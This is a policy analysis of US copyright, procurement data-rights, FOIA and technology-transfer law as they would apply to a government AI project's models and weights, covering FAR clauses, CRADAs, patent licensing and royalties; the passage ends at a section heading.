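Most of the text in a large training set belongs to outsiders, and US courts are still deciding whether a developer needs their permission. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice filed a statement on 1 September 2026 in the combined lawsuits that the *New York Times* and other publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI. According to Lowenstein's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the department advises the court to treat training on copyrighted text as fair use, which needs no permission. The department distinguishes training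 from using a model to generate text. The court does not have to follow the advice.

A state AI project would have a further defence in Section 1498 of Title 28, the compensation-only rule for government use of patents, which also applies to copyright. *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) for government-wide purchasing, explains that an owner cannot obtain an injunction or sue a contractor who infringes with the government's authorisation. A publisher could seek money in the Court of Federal Claims but could not stop the training. The standard authorisation clause covers only patents, so a project would need separate wording for copyright. That wording might not protect a company that later sold the model to private customers, because those sales would not be for the government.

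A contractor that can lawfully train a model on copyrighted books might still be unable to deliver those books to the government as part of the training set. Both the civilian and defence rules forbid contractors from delivering other people's copyrighted material unless they have obtained a licence for the government or the contracting officer allows an exception. An agency that wants to audit the training, or repeat it with another contractor, should settle before work starts whether the training set can be delivered.

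In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The rewritten FAR part on patents, data and copyright has no section on AI, so a project cannot rely on it for such a term.

### Code written inside a laboratory

Copyright in code depends heavily on the author's employer. Section 105 of Title 17, as printed in govinfo's *Subject matter of copyright*, denies US copyright to works of the United States Government, meaning works that federal employees create as part of their official duties. The exception described in PolicyRisk's *Title 17, §105* covers scholarly writing by civilian faculty at military academies and similar schools, so it doesn't help an AI laboratory.

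A government-operated laboratory such as NIST's therefore has no US copyright to license in code that its own staff write. It can keep the code private, since section 105 does not require publication, and it can make a company sign an agreement before receiving a copy. But once the code is public, anyone in the United States may use or sell it. The laboratory cannot enforce an open-source licence that makes users share their improvements, or offer a start-up exclusive copyright in the code. It has more to offer if it holds a patent on the method.

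Section 105 does let the government hold copyrights that others assign to it, and *FAR Overhaul* allows agencies to require this in many contracts. So an agency can have stronger legal control over code it buys than over code its own employees write. An agency that wants enforceable licence terms on a project's software therefore has a reason to hire a contractor to write it.

Scientists at a contractor-operated laboratory are not federal employees, so copyright can cover their code, but the operating contractor usually needs permission to claim that copyright. Under the general civilian rules, a contractor applies to the contracting officer and explains how it plans to distribute the work. The officer should normally agree if copyright would help the work reach users. The officer can refuse if the government mainly wants the work for internal use, or has decided that limited distribution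 is in the national interest.

*FAR Overhaul* leaves contracts for running laboratories to each agency's own clauses. The Energy Department's clause has long let laboratory operators ask the department's patent lawyers for permission to claim copyright in software. If they get it, they can license the software commercially. The government keeps a licence to use and modify the software, and may also distribute it to the public after five years, a period the department can extend. Operators can instead release software under an open-source licence, normally after clearing the release with the office that funded the work.

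The power to grant or refuse permission to claim copyright would give the agency some influence over code from a state AI project, but refusing permission would not by itself stop publication, so the contract needs a separate limit on release. Under the civilian rules, an agency generally cannot restrict what a university publishes about unclassified basic or applied research, but it can restrict the release of software that is ready for practical use. A university could therefore publish a paper on a training technique while the agency held back the working code.

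The rule on human authorship could also limit copyright in a laboratory's code. If an AI system writes much of the code, the operator may have copyright only in the parts that its staff wrote or substantially shaped.

### How funding determines the government's rights

When the government pays for software or technical information, the contractor normally keeps ownership and the government receives a licence. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* sets out four standard licences for noncommercial work. Which one applies generally depends on who paid for the development.

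| Licence | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone | Anything, including publication and permission for others to use the work commercially |
| Government-purpose rights | Both sides | Anything inside the government, but outside it only government work; normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| Limited rights, for technical data | The contractor alone | Use inside the government, with only narrow exceptions for outsiders |
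| Restricted rights, for software | The contractor alone | Use on one computer at a time, with backup copies and some modification |

These licences do not require delivery. The contract must list what the contractor has to hand over, so an agency could have unlimited rights in weights that it never receives. If the contract includes the Pentagon's deferred ordering clause, an agency that left something off the list can still order any software or data generated under the contract until three years after it accepts the rest of the work. The civilian version of the clause also covers data that the contractor "specifically used" for the work, which might include an older model. But a contractor can withhold software developed at private expense unless another term in the contract requires its delivery.

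Nobody has settled whether weights are software or technical data. The Pentagon's definition of software includes programs, algorithms and related material that would let someone recreate them, but it excludes databases. *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), an older defence clause, defines a database as a collection of data in a form a computer can process, which describes a weights file fairly well. But weights do nothing without a program to run them, and the two together behave like one piece of software.

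If a privately trained model's weights were technical data, any agency could use them internally. If they were software, the standard licence would allow use on only one computer at a time, which makes little sense for a model that needs many linked processors. The parties should name the category in the contract or, better, negotiate a licence that sets how many copies the government may run and where.

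The rules on test results are much clearer. If the contract requires testing as part of the work, the Pentagon gets unlimited rights in the results, even if the company paid for all of the model's development. The company could not use its data rights to stop an agency from sharing safety evaluation results with Congress or another developer.

When the government buys commercial software, it normally accepts the licence that other customers get, provided the licence meets the agency's needs and complies with federal law. A leading AI company's licence would usually not include the weights.

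### Which clause numbers are current

The government is rewriting its purchasing rules, so an older template may contain the wrong clause. Since 1 February 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have used a single clause, 252.227-7989, for both noncommercial software and noncommercial technical data. The codified regulation still contains the previous technical data clause, 252.227-7013.

Civilian agencies still use 52.227-14 as their main data rights clause, though the rewrite removed 52.227-18, according to GSA, the government's central purchasing agency. Clause 52.227-14 has no equivalent of government-purpose rights, but that may soon change. On 18 September 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the government-wide rules, proposed copying much of the Pentagon's approach, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.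 The public can comment until 19 October.

National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) lists eight of 12 planned proposals so far, and Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) says the last set is expected before the end of the year. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) says the Council is also considering new numbers for every clause, beginning with 52.4. Until the rulemaking ends, a long contract should reproduce the data rights terms in full, not just cite their numbers.

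### A private model with government-funded training

Suppose an AI company has spent $2 billion of its own money training a model. The Pentagon then pays it $100 million to train the model further for military planning and network defence. The contract requires the company to deliver the final weights.

The company would probably first claim that the result is commercial software. The defence definition includes software that the public can already buy or license and that needs only minor modification for the contract. If the extra training counts as minor, the company can offer its ordinary customer licence. The Pentagon would reply that $100 million of training gave the model new abilities, and that the company has never licensed the weights themselves to the public. The definition has no test for whether a change to a model is minor. This argument would help the company less if the weights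 were technical data, because the non-commercial clause covers any portion of a commercial product that the government helped to develop.

If the model is not commercial, the parties have to work out who paid for what. The Department of Defense tells agencies to do this for the smallest part of the software that they can practicably separate, and gives a subroutine as an example. The answer for a model could depend on how engineers carry out the extra training:

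- In full further training, they adjust numbers throughout the original file. No useful part of the result is purely private or purely public, so the Pentagon would probably get government-purpose rights in the whole model.
- With an adapter, they leave the original weights alone and train a small additional set of numbers. The Pentagon would get unlimited rights in the adapter but only restricted or limited rights in the original model, without which the adapter doesn't work.

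A company could therefore choose an adapter partly to protect its rights, and the contracting officer might mistake this for a purely technical decision. Even if the company further trains the whole model, it could subtract the old weights from the new ones and claim that the government funded only the difference. Unlike a subroutine, the difference isn't a working component, so a contracting officer would have good grounds to reject the claim. The contract can avoid this argument by specifying the government's rights in the complete, working model.

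Under government-purpose rights, any federal agency could run the model or train it further. The Pentagon could also give the weights to a rival company for government work, as long as the rival agreed not to disclose them or use them commercially. The original company would keep every right it had not granted, so it could sell the new model to private customers unless classification, export rules or another contract term prevented it. The public would have paid for training that improved a commercial product, but the data rights clause would not require the company to share the revenue.

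The funding counts as mixed regardless of each side's share, even though the company here has paid 20 times as much as the government. Five years after the parties sign the contract, the government's rights would become unlimited, and it could publish the weights. If the project took two years, the company would have three years of protection after delivery. The parties can agree on a different period. A company might accept five years if it expected the model to be obsolete by then, but an old model could still be harmful, which matters to a project worried about misuse.

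How a company books its costs can also change the result. Costs charged to general overhead count as private, even if the government reimburses some of that overhead through other contracts. A company with a large defence business could pay for an important training run this way and claim the model as its own. But if the company overspends on a fixed-price contract, the extra money does not count as a private contribution, so it cannot turn a fully government-funded model into a mixed-funded one.

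The company has to list the restrictions it claims before it wins the contract, put the correct markings on what it delivers and keep records that justify them. If it delivers weights without a marking, the Pentagon can presume it has unlimited rights. The company then has six months to ask for a correction, which may be too late if the file has already left the government. Its best evidence would be a saved copy of the model from before the contract began, together with a log of who paid for each later training run. PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Reviews Technical Data Rights Paperwork* (2026) gives an estimate of 703,325 hours a year for such paperwork across 46,534 respondents.

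The Pentagon can challenge a marking only if it has reasonable grounds to think the marking is wrong, and wanting broader rights is not enough. It normally cannot require a company to give up rights in privately developed software as a condition of winning the contract. It can offer to buy those rights, but a company with few competitors could charge a high price. The Pentagon can also accept narrower rights than the standard licence gives in return for something such as a lower price, but never less than limited or restricted rights.

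At a civilian agency, the same deal would be riskier for both sides, at least until the proposed rules take effect. The agency would usually get unlimited rights if it considered the final weights data first produced under the contract, but only restricted rights if it considered them a minor modification of private software. The standard clause has no option in between, so the parties would have to negotiate their own version of government-purpose rights.

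### Whether a public-records request could reach the weights

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a competitor, request records from a federal agency. If someone requested a model's weights, the agency would first have to decide whether they were agency records. The Supreme Court ruled in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that research data held by a grant recipient were not agency records, even though the agency had a right to obtain them. Weights that stayed on a contractor's servers would probably have the same protection, unless the contractor was storing them for the agency.

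Software can fall outside the act even when it comes from a national laboratory. In *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), a federal court in California rejected a request for videoconferencing software developed at Sandia, partly because the program revealed nothing about how the department worked. An agency could make the same argument about a general-purpose model. The argument would be weaker for a model that the agency used to make decisions about people, because the weights would then affect how the agency worked.

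If the weights were an agency record, the agency would need an exemption to withhold them. Classification would be the strongest ground. Another exemption covers information protected by a separate statute, and one such statute lets the Pentagon withhold military technical data that requires an export licence. If a company supplied the weights, the agency could rely on the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), at least where the owner keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. Contract markings help to prove this confidentiality. A company that had delivered its weights unmarked and given the government unlimited rights would find it harder to show that it expected secrecy.

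Unclassified weights that federal employees trained at a government-operated laboratory are the most exposed to disclosure. The commercial exemption applies to information obtained from a "person", which does not include the federal government. The laboratory could not rely on copyright either. A CRADA would let it keep some results confidential for a limited time, but only if it had trained the model with a partner.

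The act has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps of explosives stores, but left it free to try other grounds. A government-operated laboratory that expected to train a dangerous but unclassified model would need Congress to exempt the model's weights by statute before anyone requested them.

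## Following a technology from the laboratory to a licensee

Even a laboratory that can legally keep a model to itself has a duty under the Stevenson-Wydler Act to look for outside users of its technology. The duty is broad but almost impossible to enforce. More detailed rules apply once a company wants to do joint research with the laboratory or license a government-owned patent.

### What the act requires of a laboratory and its staff

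Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of Federal technology* section (15 U.S.C. 3710), technology transfer is a responsibility of every scientist and engineer in a federal laboratory, "consistent with mission responsibilities". The laboratory's director must make sure that efforts to transfer technology count in an employee's favour in job descriptions, promotion policies and performance evaluations. A researcher who helps a company adopt a training method should therefore get credit for it at the next review. The act does not require similar credit for showing that a method is too dangerous to release, so a state AI project would have to write that rule itself.

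Every federal laboratory must also have a transfer office, although an existing department can do the work. A laboratory with 200 or more technical positions needs at least one full-time post in the office, and its agency must provide enough money for the work. The office assesses which research projects might have commercial uses, publicises the laboratory's technology and gives technical help to state and local officials.

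These duties also cover laboratories run by contractors. According to NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer, Fiscal Year 2020* (2022), a federal laboratory is one that an agency owns, leases or otherwise uses and that the government funds, whoever operates it. A government contract alone would not normally make an AI company's own offices a federal laboratory, but a research site that an agency leased and funded for the project might qualify, even if only company employees worked there.

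### Who decides what is appropriate

The government has to transfer technology only "where appropriate", and a scientist's duty to do so depends on the laboratory's mission. The act defines neither phrase, but the agency decides how they apply, because under *Title 15* of the U.S. Code a laboratory may transfer technology only in line with its agency's practices and policies. A scientist who thinks every hospital should have the project's model cannot use the act to overrule an agency that has decided to withhold it.

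A drafter can do more with the mission qualifier, because each agency must determine each laboratory's mission separately. If the project's mission were to build advanced AI for American industry, almost any licence would be consistent with it. If the mission were to build the technology and prevent its misuse, a scientist could refuse to help with a risky licence without neglecting a duty. "Where appropriate" is more flexible but less stable, since a new agency head could decide that a release was now appropriate, whereas a mission that Congress wrote into the project's statute would survive a change of administration.

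The 1987 executive order that extended Bayh-Dole policy to large companies has its own exception, which lets an agency head exclude any technology whose transfer would harm national security. The exception limits only the order's instructions, not the act, but it suggests that the Reagan administration did not think its policy required agencies to transfer every technology.

Neither qualifier appears in the sentence about ensuring "full use" of research results or in the rule on promotions. A company that wanted the project's technology would probably quote the sentence on full use. The agency could reply that use inside the government also counts, and that the next sentence limits transfer to appropriate cases.

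### A duty that nobody can take to court

Section 3710 doesn't expressly let companies or citizens sue, and a court is unlikely to infer that right. A company could try suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited lawsuits over an agency's inaction to specific steps that the law requires the agency to take. The duty to strive to transfer technology is too general to qualify. The duty to set up a transfer office is specific enough, but enforcing it wouldn't give the company a model.

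People who object to a transfer also struggle in court, because they must show that it harms them. In 2019 a federal court in Maryland dismissed a campaign group's challenge to an exclusive licence from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a cancer treatment, because the group lacked standing to sue. Courts are therefore unlikely to force a state AI project to release its technology, and a member of the public who feared a release could not rely on them to stop it.

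The duty works through budgets and paperwork. Each agency with a federal laboratory must send the White House budget office a yearly report on technology transfer as part of its budget request. The report gives the number of patents the agency applied for and received, the number of licences that earned royalties, the total royalty income and the time each licence took to negotiate, along with the agency's plans for securing rights in inventions with commercial promise. According to NIST's *2020 Technology Transfer Report Guidance*, the report goes to the agency's own budget examiner by 31 January, and the Commerce Department then combines the figures for the President and Congress. Even agencies whose work is far from high technology comply. The Department of the Interior's *FY 2025 DOI Technology Transfer Report* (2026) cites the act as the reason it exists and includes work on bird habitats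 in the Mississippi Delta.

Agencies must report figures on transfers and income, and may add any other measure they consider relevant. A state AI project could therefore also report how many technologies it had withheld and why. Without such a measure, a project that withheld everything would report only zeros to the officials who examine its budget.

The act also funds staff who promote transfer. Agencies contribute 0.008 percent of their laboratory budgets to the Federal Laboratory Consortium (FLC), which trains transfer staff and helps companies find what they need in the laboratories. That comes to $800,000 on a budget of $10 billion. Some agencies spend far more on their own programmes. Nuclear News' *DOE awards $35M to help commercialize national lab technologies* (2025) reports that the Energy Department gave more than $35 million to 42 projects to bring laboratory technology, including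 AI, to market, and that public and private partners would add over $21 million.

FLC (2026) reported in July that the White House science office had recommended giving industry wider access to national laboratories, NASA centres and military research sites. No company could sue a laboratory director for withholding a model, but the director would be going against that recommendation and the usual practice of the laboratory's own transfer office.

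### A CRADA from the first meeting to the results

Suppose a national laboratory and an AI company want to develop a method for running large models on a quarter of the usual number of chips. The laboratory has a supercomputer and good mathematicians, and the company has engineers and a model to test. They would probably sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a.

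The laboratory can choose the company without holding a competition, because a CRADA is not a procurement contract. The director must give special consideration to small businesses and prefer firms located in the United States that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. If a foreign company or government controls the partner, the director also considers whether the relevant foreign government lets American organisations join similar agreements. These rules still allow a laboratory to choose one of the largest AI companies. The Energy Department's standard operating contract also requires opportunities for joint research and exclusive licences to be advertised widely, which makes a purely private arrangement harder.

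The partners then agree on a statement of work. At a contractor-operated laboratory, this is normally a joint work statement, which describes the purpose and scope of the research and assigns each side's rights and responsibilities. The scope deserves as much attention as the licensing terms because the company's rights extend to inventions made under the agreement. If the statement covered "efficient use of AI models", the company might claim rights in much of the laboratory's other AI research. Naming the method and the planned tests would make that claim far smaller.

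The laboratory cannot pay the company, but it could give the company months of supercomputer time. This makes the ban on paying partners less restrictive for AI research, because computing is one of the largest costs of training a model. The company can pay the laboratory, which can use the money to hire extra researchers without counting them towards the agency's staffing limit.

Rights in an invention depend on who made it:

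- If only the company's employees made it, the company can keep title, and the government normally gets a government-use licence.
- If a laboratory employee made it or helped to make it, the laboratory must give the company the option of an exclusive licence in a field of use that they negotiated in advance.

A field of use is the part of the market that a licence covers. The statute does not set its width, so the negotiators decide how much exclusivity the company can demand. In the example, "models on mobile phones" would leave most uses open to other companies, while "large language models" would cover nearly every use of the method. If several companies join the same CRADA, the laboratory must offer them rights that together equal one exclusive licence. The laboratory may, but need not, also license an older government patent that falls directly within the scope of the work.

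The option covers only inventions. The laboratory may also license other intellectual property, such as code or a trained model, but the statute does not require it to. The company could therefore insist on an exclusive option for the new method but not on a copy of the laboratory's weights. A project could work with industry and still keep its models, as long as it did not promise them in the agreement.

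After granting an exclusive licence, the government can require the company to license others only in exceptional circumstances. The grounds are the same as those for march-in, except that they do not include failure to put the invention to use. So a company could take an exclusive licence to the chip-saving method and leave it unused to hold back its competitors. To get the method used, the project would need to write deadlines and a right to cancel the licence into the agreement. The manufacturing promise has mattered most in semiconductors, above all in the 1990s agreement on extreme ultraviolet lithography.

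The agency has 30 days to review a proposed CRADA. At a government-operated laboratory, the agency head can reserve the right to reject or change the agreement within that time, and the agreement stands if they do nothing. A contractor-operated laboratory normally needs the agency's approval before it signs, although the agency may waive this requirement. Thirty days is very little time to judge whether a new AI method could be dangerous. An agency with contractor-operated laboratories could decline to waive its review for AI agreements and ask for changes until it was satisfied. At a government-operated laboratory, the project would need an internal rule requiring a safety review of risky proposals before the 30 days began.

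Once the work is under way, the laboratory must keep the company's trade secrets confidential indefinitely. New results of the joint research can stay confidential for up to five years if they would have been a trade secret had they come from the company. This protection also exempts them from public-records requests. Since 2021 an agency has been able to extend it to a total of 30 years, but only if the information could reasonably need that long "to reach commercialization". Danger alone is therefore not a reason to grant an extension. A project could plausibly seek 30 years for a model it hoped to license later, but not for one it never intended to release.

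### Licensing a patent the government already owns

A company that wants an existing invention can apply for a licence without doing any joint research. Sections 207 to 209 of the patent statute (Title 35) cover patents that the government owns, mainly on inventions by federal employees and by contractors that did not keep title. Section 207 allows agencies to license these patents but does not require them to, so an agency can refuse every application to license a dangerous method.

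Each applicant must submit a plan for developing or marketing the invention, which the agency keeps confidential. A licensee that will use or sell the invention in the United States must normally agree to manufacture its products substantially there. A non-exclusive licence requires little else. Before granting an exclusive one, section 209 requires the agency to establish that:

- exclusivity is a reasonable and necessary incentive to attract the investment the invention needs, or to promote its use in some other way
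- the licence would serve the public, judging by the applicant's plans and abilities, and is no more exclusive than it needs to be
- the applicant has committed to putting the invention into practical use within a reasonable time
- the licence would not tend to lessen competition substantially or conflict with antitrust law
- where foreign patents are involved, the licence would help the government or American industry in foreign trade

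The agency must also give public notice at least 15 days before it grants an exclusive licence, and must consider any comments. Small businesses have first preference if they are at least as likely as other applicants to bring the invention into use. Under the regulations, someone who objected in time and might be damaged by the licence can appeal within the agency. Inventions made under a CRADA are exempt from the notice requirement, presumably because the partner negotiated its option before the invention existed.

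If NIST employees had invented the chip-saving method by themselves, a leading AI company would struggle to justify an exclusive licence. It could probably add the method to its software in a few weeks and would profit from doing so even if its competitors had it too. Exclusivity would not be necessary to attract investment, and it might lessen competition. A start-up that had to design and manufacture a new chip around the method would have a much better case. Many AI methods cost little to adopt once invented, so the exclusivity test should result in non-exclusive licences for most of the project's patents.

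Inventions made at the Energy Department's contractor-operated laboratories often fall outside these sections because the contractor owns the inventions. The contractor licenses them under Bayh-Dole and its management contract, with no 15-day federal notice. The public would therefore have less warning of an exclusive licence from a project at a national laboratory than from one at NIST. Congress could extend the notice rule to these laboratories, or the department could write it into their management contracts.

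### Exclusive, shared or free

An owner can also dedicate an invention to the public, which means giving up its exclusive rights so that anyone can use it. The choice between dedication, a non-exclusive licence and an exclusive licence affects the technology's commercial value and the laboratory's control over it.

| | Exclusive licence | Non-exclusive licence | Dedication to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
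| Who may use it | One company, within its field | Each company that gets a licence | Anyone |
| Incentive for costly development | Strong | Weaker, since competitors can get the same licence | Weakest |
| Effect on competition | One company can shut out the others | Several companies can compete | Open to all, though only some can afford the computing |
| Laboratory's control afterwards | Conditions on one licensee, and a right to cancel | Conditions on many licensees, which are harder to monitor | Practically none |

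In December 2024 the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear Energy told the national laboratories, in *Policy Guidance* (Goff, 2024), to prefer dedicating to the public or non-exclusively licensing any technology that the office had funded, even partly. Goff, the office's principal deputy, considered exclusive licences generally counterproductive because the office wanted new reactor and fuel technology to spread quickly. A laboratory that still wanted to grant one was expected to consult the office and the department's patent lawyers first. The guidance did not override the laws that keep some research secret or a CRADA partner's option to an exclusive licence.

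The guidance expressly left the operating contractors' legal rights unchanged, so a laboratory could in theory have ignored it. But the office also planned to review each laboratory's licensing, at most once a year, and to use the results when deciding on further funding. Few laboratories would risk their research budget over one licence, so the agency could influence inventions it did not own without any change in statute.

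The main published objection is an IPWatchdog opinion piece, *The Department of Energy’s Technology Giveaway*. It describes the guidance as a return to the policies before Bayh-Dole, which it says helped foreign competitors. Small reactor companies have to raise large sums from investors to get through years of regulation, and the article argues that they cannot do so without strong patent protection. It also claims that the department has resisted Bayh-Dole since 1980 and that people in the laboratories object at considerable risk.

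The investment argument is persuasive for reactors, which are expensive to build once the research is finished. The article goes too far in claiming that the guidance would override Bayh-Dole, since the contractors kept their rights, but it is right that funding pressure can make those rights hard to use. It gives no figures for licences that companies lost or investors who withdrew. The guidance also gives no evidence for its claim that exclusive licences slow the spread of technology.

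The investment argument is weaker for a training method, for the same reasons that section 209's test is hard to pass. But non-exclusive licensing and dedication are usually riskier for AI than for reactors. A company that reads about a new fuel design still needs a factory, nuclear material and a licence from the regulator, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. The policy that does most for competition would therefore leave the project with the least control over a dangerous model. A project could sensibly dedicate its safety tests to the public, license its ordinary efficiency methods to any American company and keep its model weights private, but it would need a separate policy for each.

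An agency can withdraw guidance as easily as issue it, so a laboratory should check that the nuclear policy is still in force before relying on it. The same method would work in the opposite direction. An agency that funded a state AI project could expect laboratories to consult it before publishing or licensing a model, and could consider whether they had done so when it renewed their funding.

### Whether the project could sell access itself

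The project could also keep the weights and sell access to the model, as the leading AI companies do. Section 3710 restricts competition with the private sector, but that rule probably would not stop a part of the laboratory other than its transfer office from selling access. Under the rule, a transfer office may not "substantially compete with similar services available in the private sector". This covers only the office and any other body that does the office's work, and it would stop the office from setting up as a rival to private technology brokers or consultants.

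Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, a category with its own purchasing rules. Under those rules, a centre should not use its privileged information or facilities to compete with private companies, although it can do outside work that they do not offer. The department has a similar policy for work that its laboratories do for paying customers. A national laboratory that sold a general-purpose chatbot would probably draw complaints from companies that sell one.

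However, if the project's model could do things that no commercial model could, the laboratory could argue that no similar service existed. The restriction would then be weakest for the most capable models, whose release needs the most care. The argument would no longer hold once a private company offered something comparable, perhaps using methods it had licensed from the project, and the laboratory might then have to stop selling its service.

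The rules on revenue also favour licensing. An agency must normally pay its earnings into the Treasury unless Congress has provided otherwise, but it can keep royalties from licences and share them with inventors and laboratories. A government-operated laboratory that sold access to a model might therefore have to pay for the servers without keeping the income. If it licensed the model to a company instead, it could keep the royalties and avoid the server costs.

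These rules would probably steer a project towards licensing its technology to companies, but would not require it to give them the weights. The project could license a company to sell access while the model stayed on government servers. It could also run the model as a user facility, like the supercomputers and X-ray sources that the Energy Department already opens to outside researchers. Researchers who publish their results normally use these facilities free, and those who keep their results private pay the full cost. Under either arrangement, the project could monitor use of the model and cut off a customer who misused it. Congress could also authorise the project to sell access directly and keep the revenue.

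### How much technology leaves the laboratories

Joint research is common, but licensing earns very little. The Commerce Department's summary for fiscal year 2020 covers 11 agencies, although some could not supply every figure.

| Federal laboratories | Fiscal year 2016 | Fiscal year 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active CRADAs | 11,119 | 13,271 |
| New CRADAs | 5,027 | 3,937 |
| Active licences | 8,950 | 8,865 |
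| New licences | 1,099 | 1,434 |
| Income from licences | $173.0 million | $95.2 million |

In 2020, the government spent $64.6 billion on research in its laboratories and earned about 15 cents from licences for every $100 it spent. Fewer than one in five of the licences that earned money were exclusive. The Defense Department had just over half of the active CRADAs, while the Department of Health and Human Services earned more than half of the licence income.

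The Energy Department's figures are the most relevant to AI. The department had 4,862 active licences, of which only 816 were for inventions. The rest were for other kinds of intellectual property, probably mostly software. A laboratory with a trained model to license could therefore consult experienced colleagues, though few of them would have handled anything as sensitive.

More recent counts come from individual agencies and laboratories and vary widely. The Department of the Interior's *FY 2024 DOI Technology Transfer Report* (2025) lists 23 CRADAs and 44 active licences. NIST's *Technology Partnerships Office FY25 Snapshot* lists 234 new CRADAs in a single year, with $6.3 million in contributions. Sandia signed 72 CRADAs in fiscal year 2024, its second-highest number ever. A staff member attributed this partly to publicity about earlier successes and to more federal funding (Grover,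 NM Political Report). The Idaho National Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear energy, had 473 active licences by the end of fiscal year 2023 (INL, 2023).

NIH reported $210.6 million in royalties for fiscal year 2024, more than twice what all 11 agencies had earned from licences four years earlier. Over 1,000 products based on its technology were on the market, from drugs to research reagents. Medicine suits this system unusually well because a patent can protect a drug for years after approval. AI methods can become obsolete much sooner, so NIH's figures are a poor guide to what a state AI project would earn.

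Inventions that universities and companies make with federal funding follow a similar pattern. In April 2026, GAO reported on about 50,000 inventions that funding recipients had disclosed to 30 agencies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 (GAO-26-107971). The recipients had kept title to 56 percent, declined it for 21 percent, and were still deciding on most of the rest. They cited low commercial potential in 72 percent of the cases where they declined. Large companies declined most often, at 28 percent, and small companies least often, at 8 percent.

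Keeping title to an invention does not guarantee a product. Energy Department officials told GAO that licensed inventions made up about 11 percent of the department's data in the iEdison reporting system, and commercialised ones about 2 percent. A group representing small businesses said the reporting rules were a minor problem compared with finding money for the years between early research and a first sale. An AI method that already works inside a large company's products would be past that stage.

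The figures may also miss a good deal of AI research. Some recipients decline title to software inventions because they prefer copyright or trade secrecy. Others may never report an invention because the researchers do not realise that they have made one. GAO could not measure how often this happens because recipients cannot use iEdison to report that a project produced no inventions, so an empty record could mean either that there were none or that the contractor failed to report them. A state AI project should therefore require each contractor to certify regularly that it has reported all its inventions, as the Energy Department already does when an award ends.

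## Weighing what laboratories, operators and AI companies would gain

Most federal laboratories earn so little from licences that few of their staff stand to gain or lose much money from any one decision. A government AI project could change this, because a model or training method that every leading company wanted might earn more than all the laboratories' current licences together. The scientists and directors involved would share in that income, and the companies that helped to build the model would have their own products to protect. Not all of these people and companies would gain from releasing the model, and some would prefer to see it released to one company only.

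### What federal inventors receive

A government-operated laboratory pays its inventors a share of the royalties from their inventions. Under the U.S. Code's *Distribution of royalties received by Federal agencies* (2024), inventors who have assigned their rights to the government receive the first $2,000 of each year's royalties and at least 15 percent of the rest. No one may receive more than $150,000 a year without the President's approval. The payments continue after an inventor leaves the government.

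At the minimum rate, a sole inventor reaches the $150,000 cap once an invention earns about $989,000 in a year. A bigger licence brings that inventor nothing extra, so there is no personal reason to hold out for a billion-dollar deal. But $150,000 is a large addition to a civil service salary, and an inventor earns none of it if the laboratory dedicates the method to the public or withholds it.

The royalty share applies only to inventions. An engineer who spent two years training a model but invented nothing patentable would have no automatic claim to income from the weights. But the laboratory may use its royalties to reward developers of sensitive or classified technology, even if that technology has no commercial application. A project could therefore pay bonuses to staff who worked on a model it meant to withhold, but only if it had royalties from something else.

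If an agency doesn't intend to patent an employee's invention or otherwise promote its commercial use, the U.S. Code requires the agency to let the employee take title to it, with the government keeping a licence to use it. An agency that shelved a dangerous training method might have to give ownership of it to the inventor, who could license it to an AI company. The agency could prevent this by applying for a patent itself, but the application would normally become public. Congress should exempt inventions from this rule if a state AI project withholds them for safety reasons.

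After paying inventors, the agency divides the remaining income among its laboratories, and the one that made the invention gets the largest share. Each laboratory can spend its share on research, training or further licensing, but must commit the money by the end of the second fiscal year after the year it arrives. Laboratory directors value this income because Congress has not already decided how it will be spent.

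### How the Energy Department pays its operators

At a contractor-operated laboratory, the Energy Department reimburses the contractor's costs and pays it a fee. The standard contract makes technology transfer part of the laboratory's mission and treats the costs of patenting and licensing as reimbursable. The contractor therefore risks little of its own money when it tries to license an invention.

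The fee depends partly on an annual rating. The department's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the 17 national laboratories, has graded its operators on eight goals. Technology transfer has been one objective within the business systems goal, alongside purchasing and personnel, and scientific results have counted for much more. The fee is usually less than 1 percent of the laboratory's budget, so licensing one AI model, however valuable, would earn an operator very little through its rating.

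Keeping the contract matters far more to an operator than the fee does. A university that runs a national laboratory gains prestige and research connections that it would lose with the contract, so it has good reason to do whatever the department's leaders emphasise, whether that is licensing models quickly or withholding them carefully. A drafter could therefore make the secure handling of models a rated goal with at least as much weight as technology transfer.

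University operators may also judge a licence mainly by the income it brings. Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan (2018) argue in *Universities* that Congress passed Bayh-Dole to get inventions into use, not to benefit universities, and that universities seem to have lost sight of this. Such a university might neglect a cheap safety tool that thousands of developers could use and focus on a method that a single company would pay for.

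Individual scientists could make much more from a spin-out than from royalties. The $150,000 royalty cap does not apply to an operating contractor's employees, and there is no limit on what scientists can earn from shares in a new company. Some laboratories also offer entrepreneurial leave. Since 1994, Sandia has let employees leave to start or expand a company and return within two years. Being able to return protects them from much of the risk of failure.

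Spin-outs often want an exclusive licence because their investors want one. CSIS's *Universities, Patents, and the Future of U.S. Competitiveness* gives the example of drugs, which are risky because fewer than 14 percent pass clinical trials. Even if an AI method carried far less risk, a scientist who owned shares in a spin-out would profit from keeping competitors from using the method.

### A laboratory with a billion dollars of patent income

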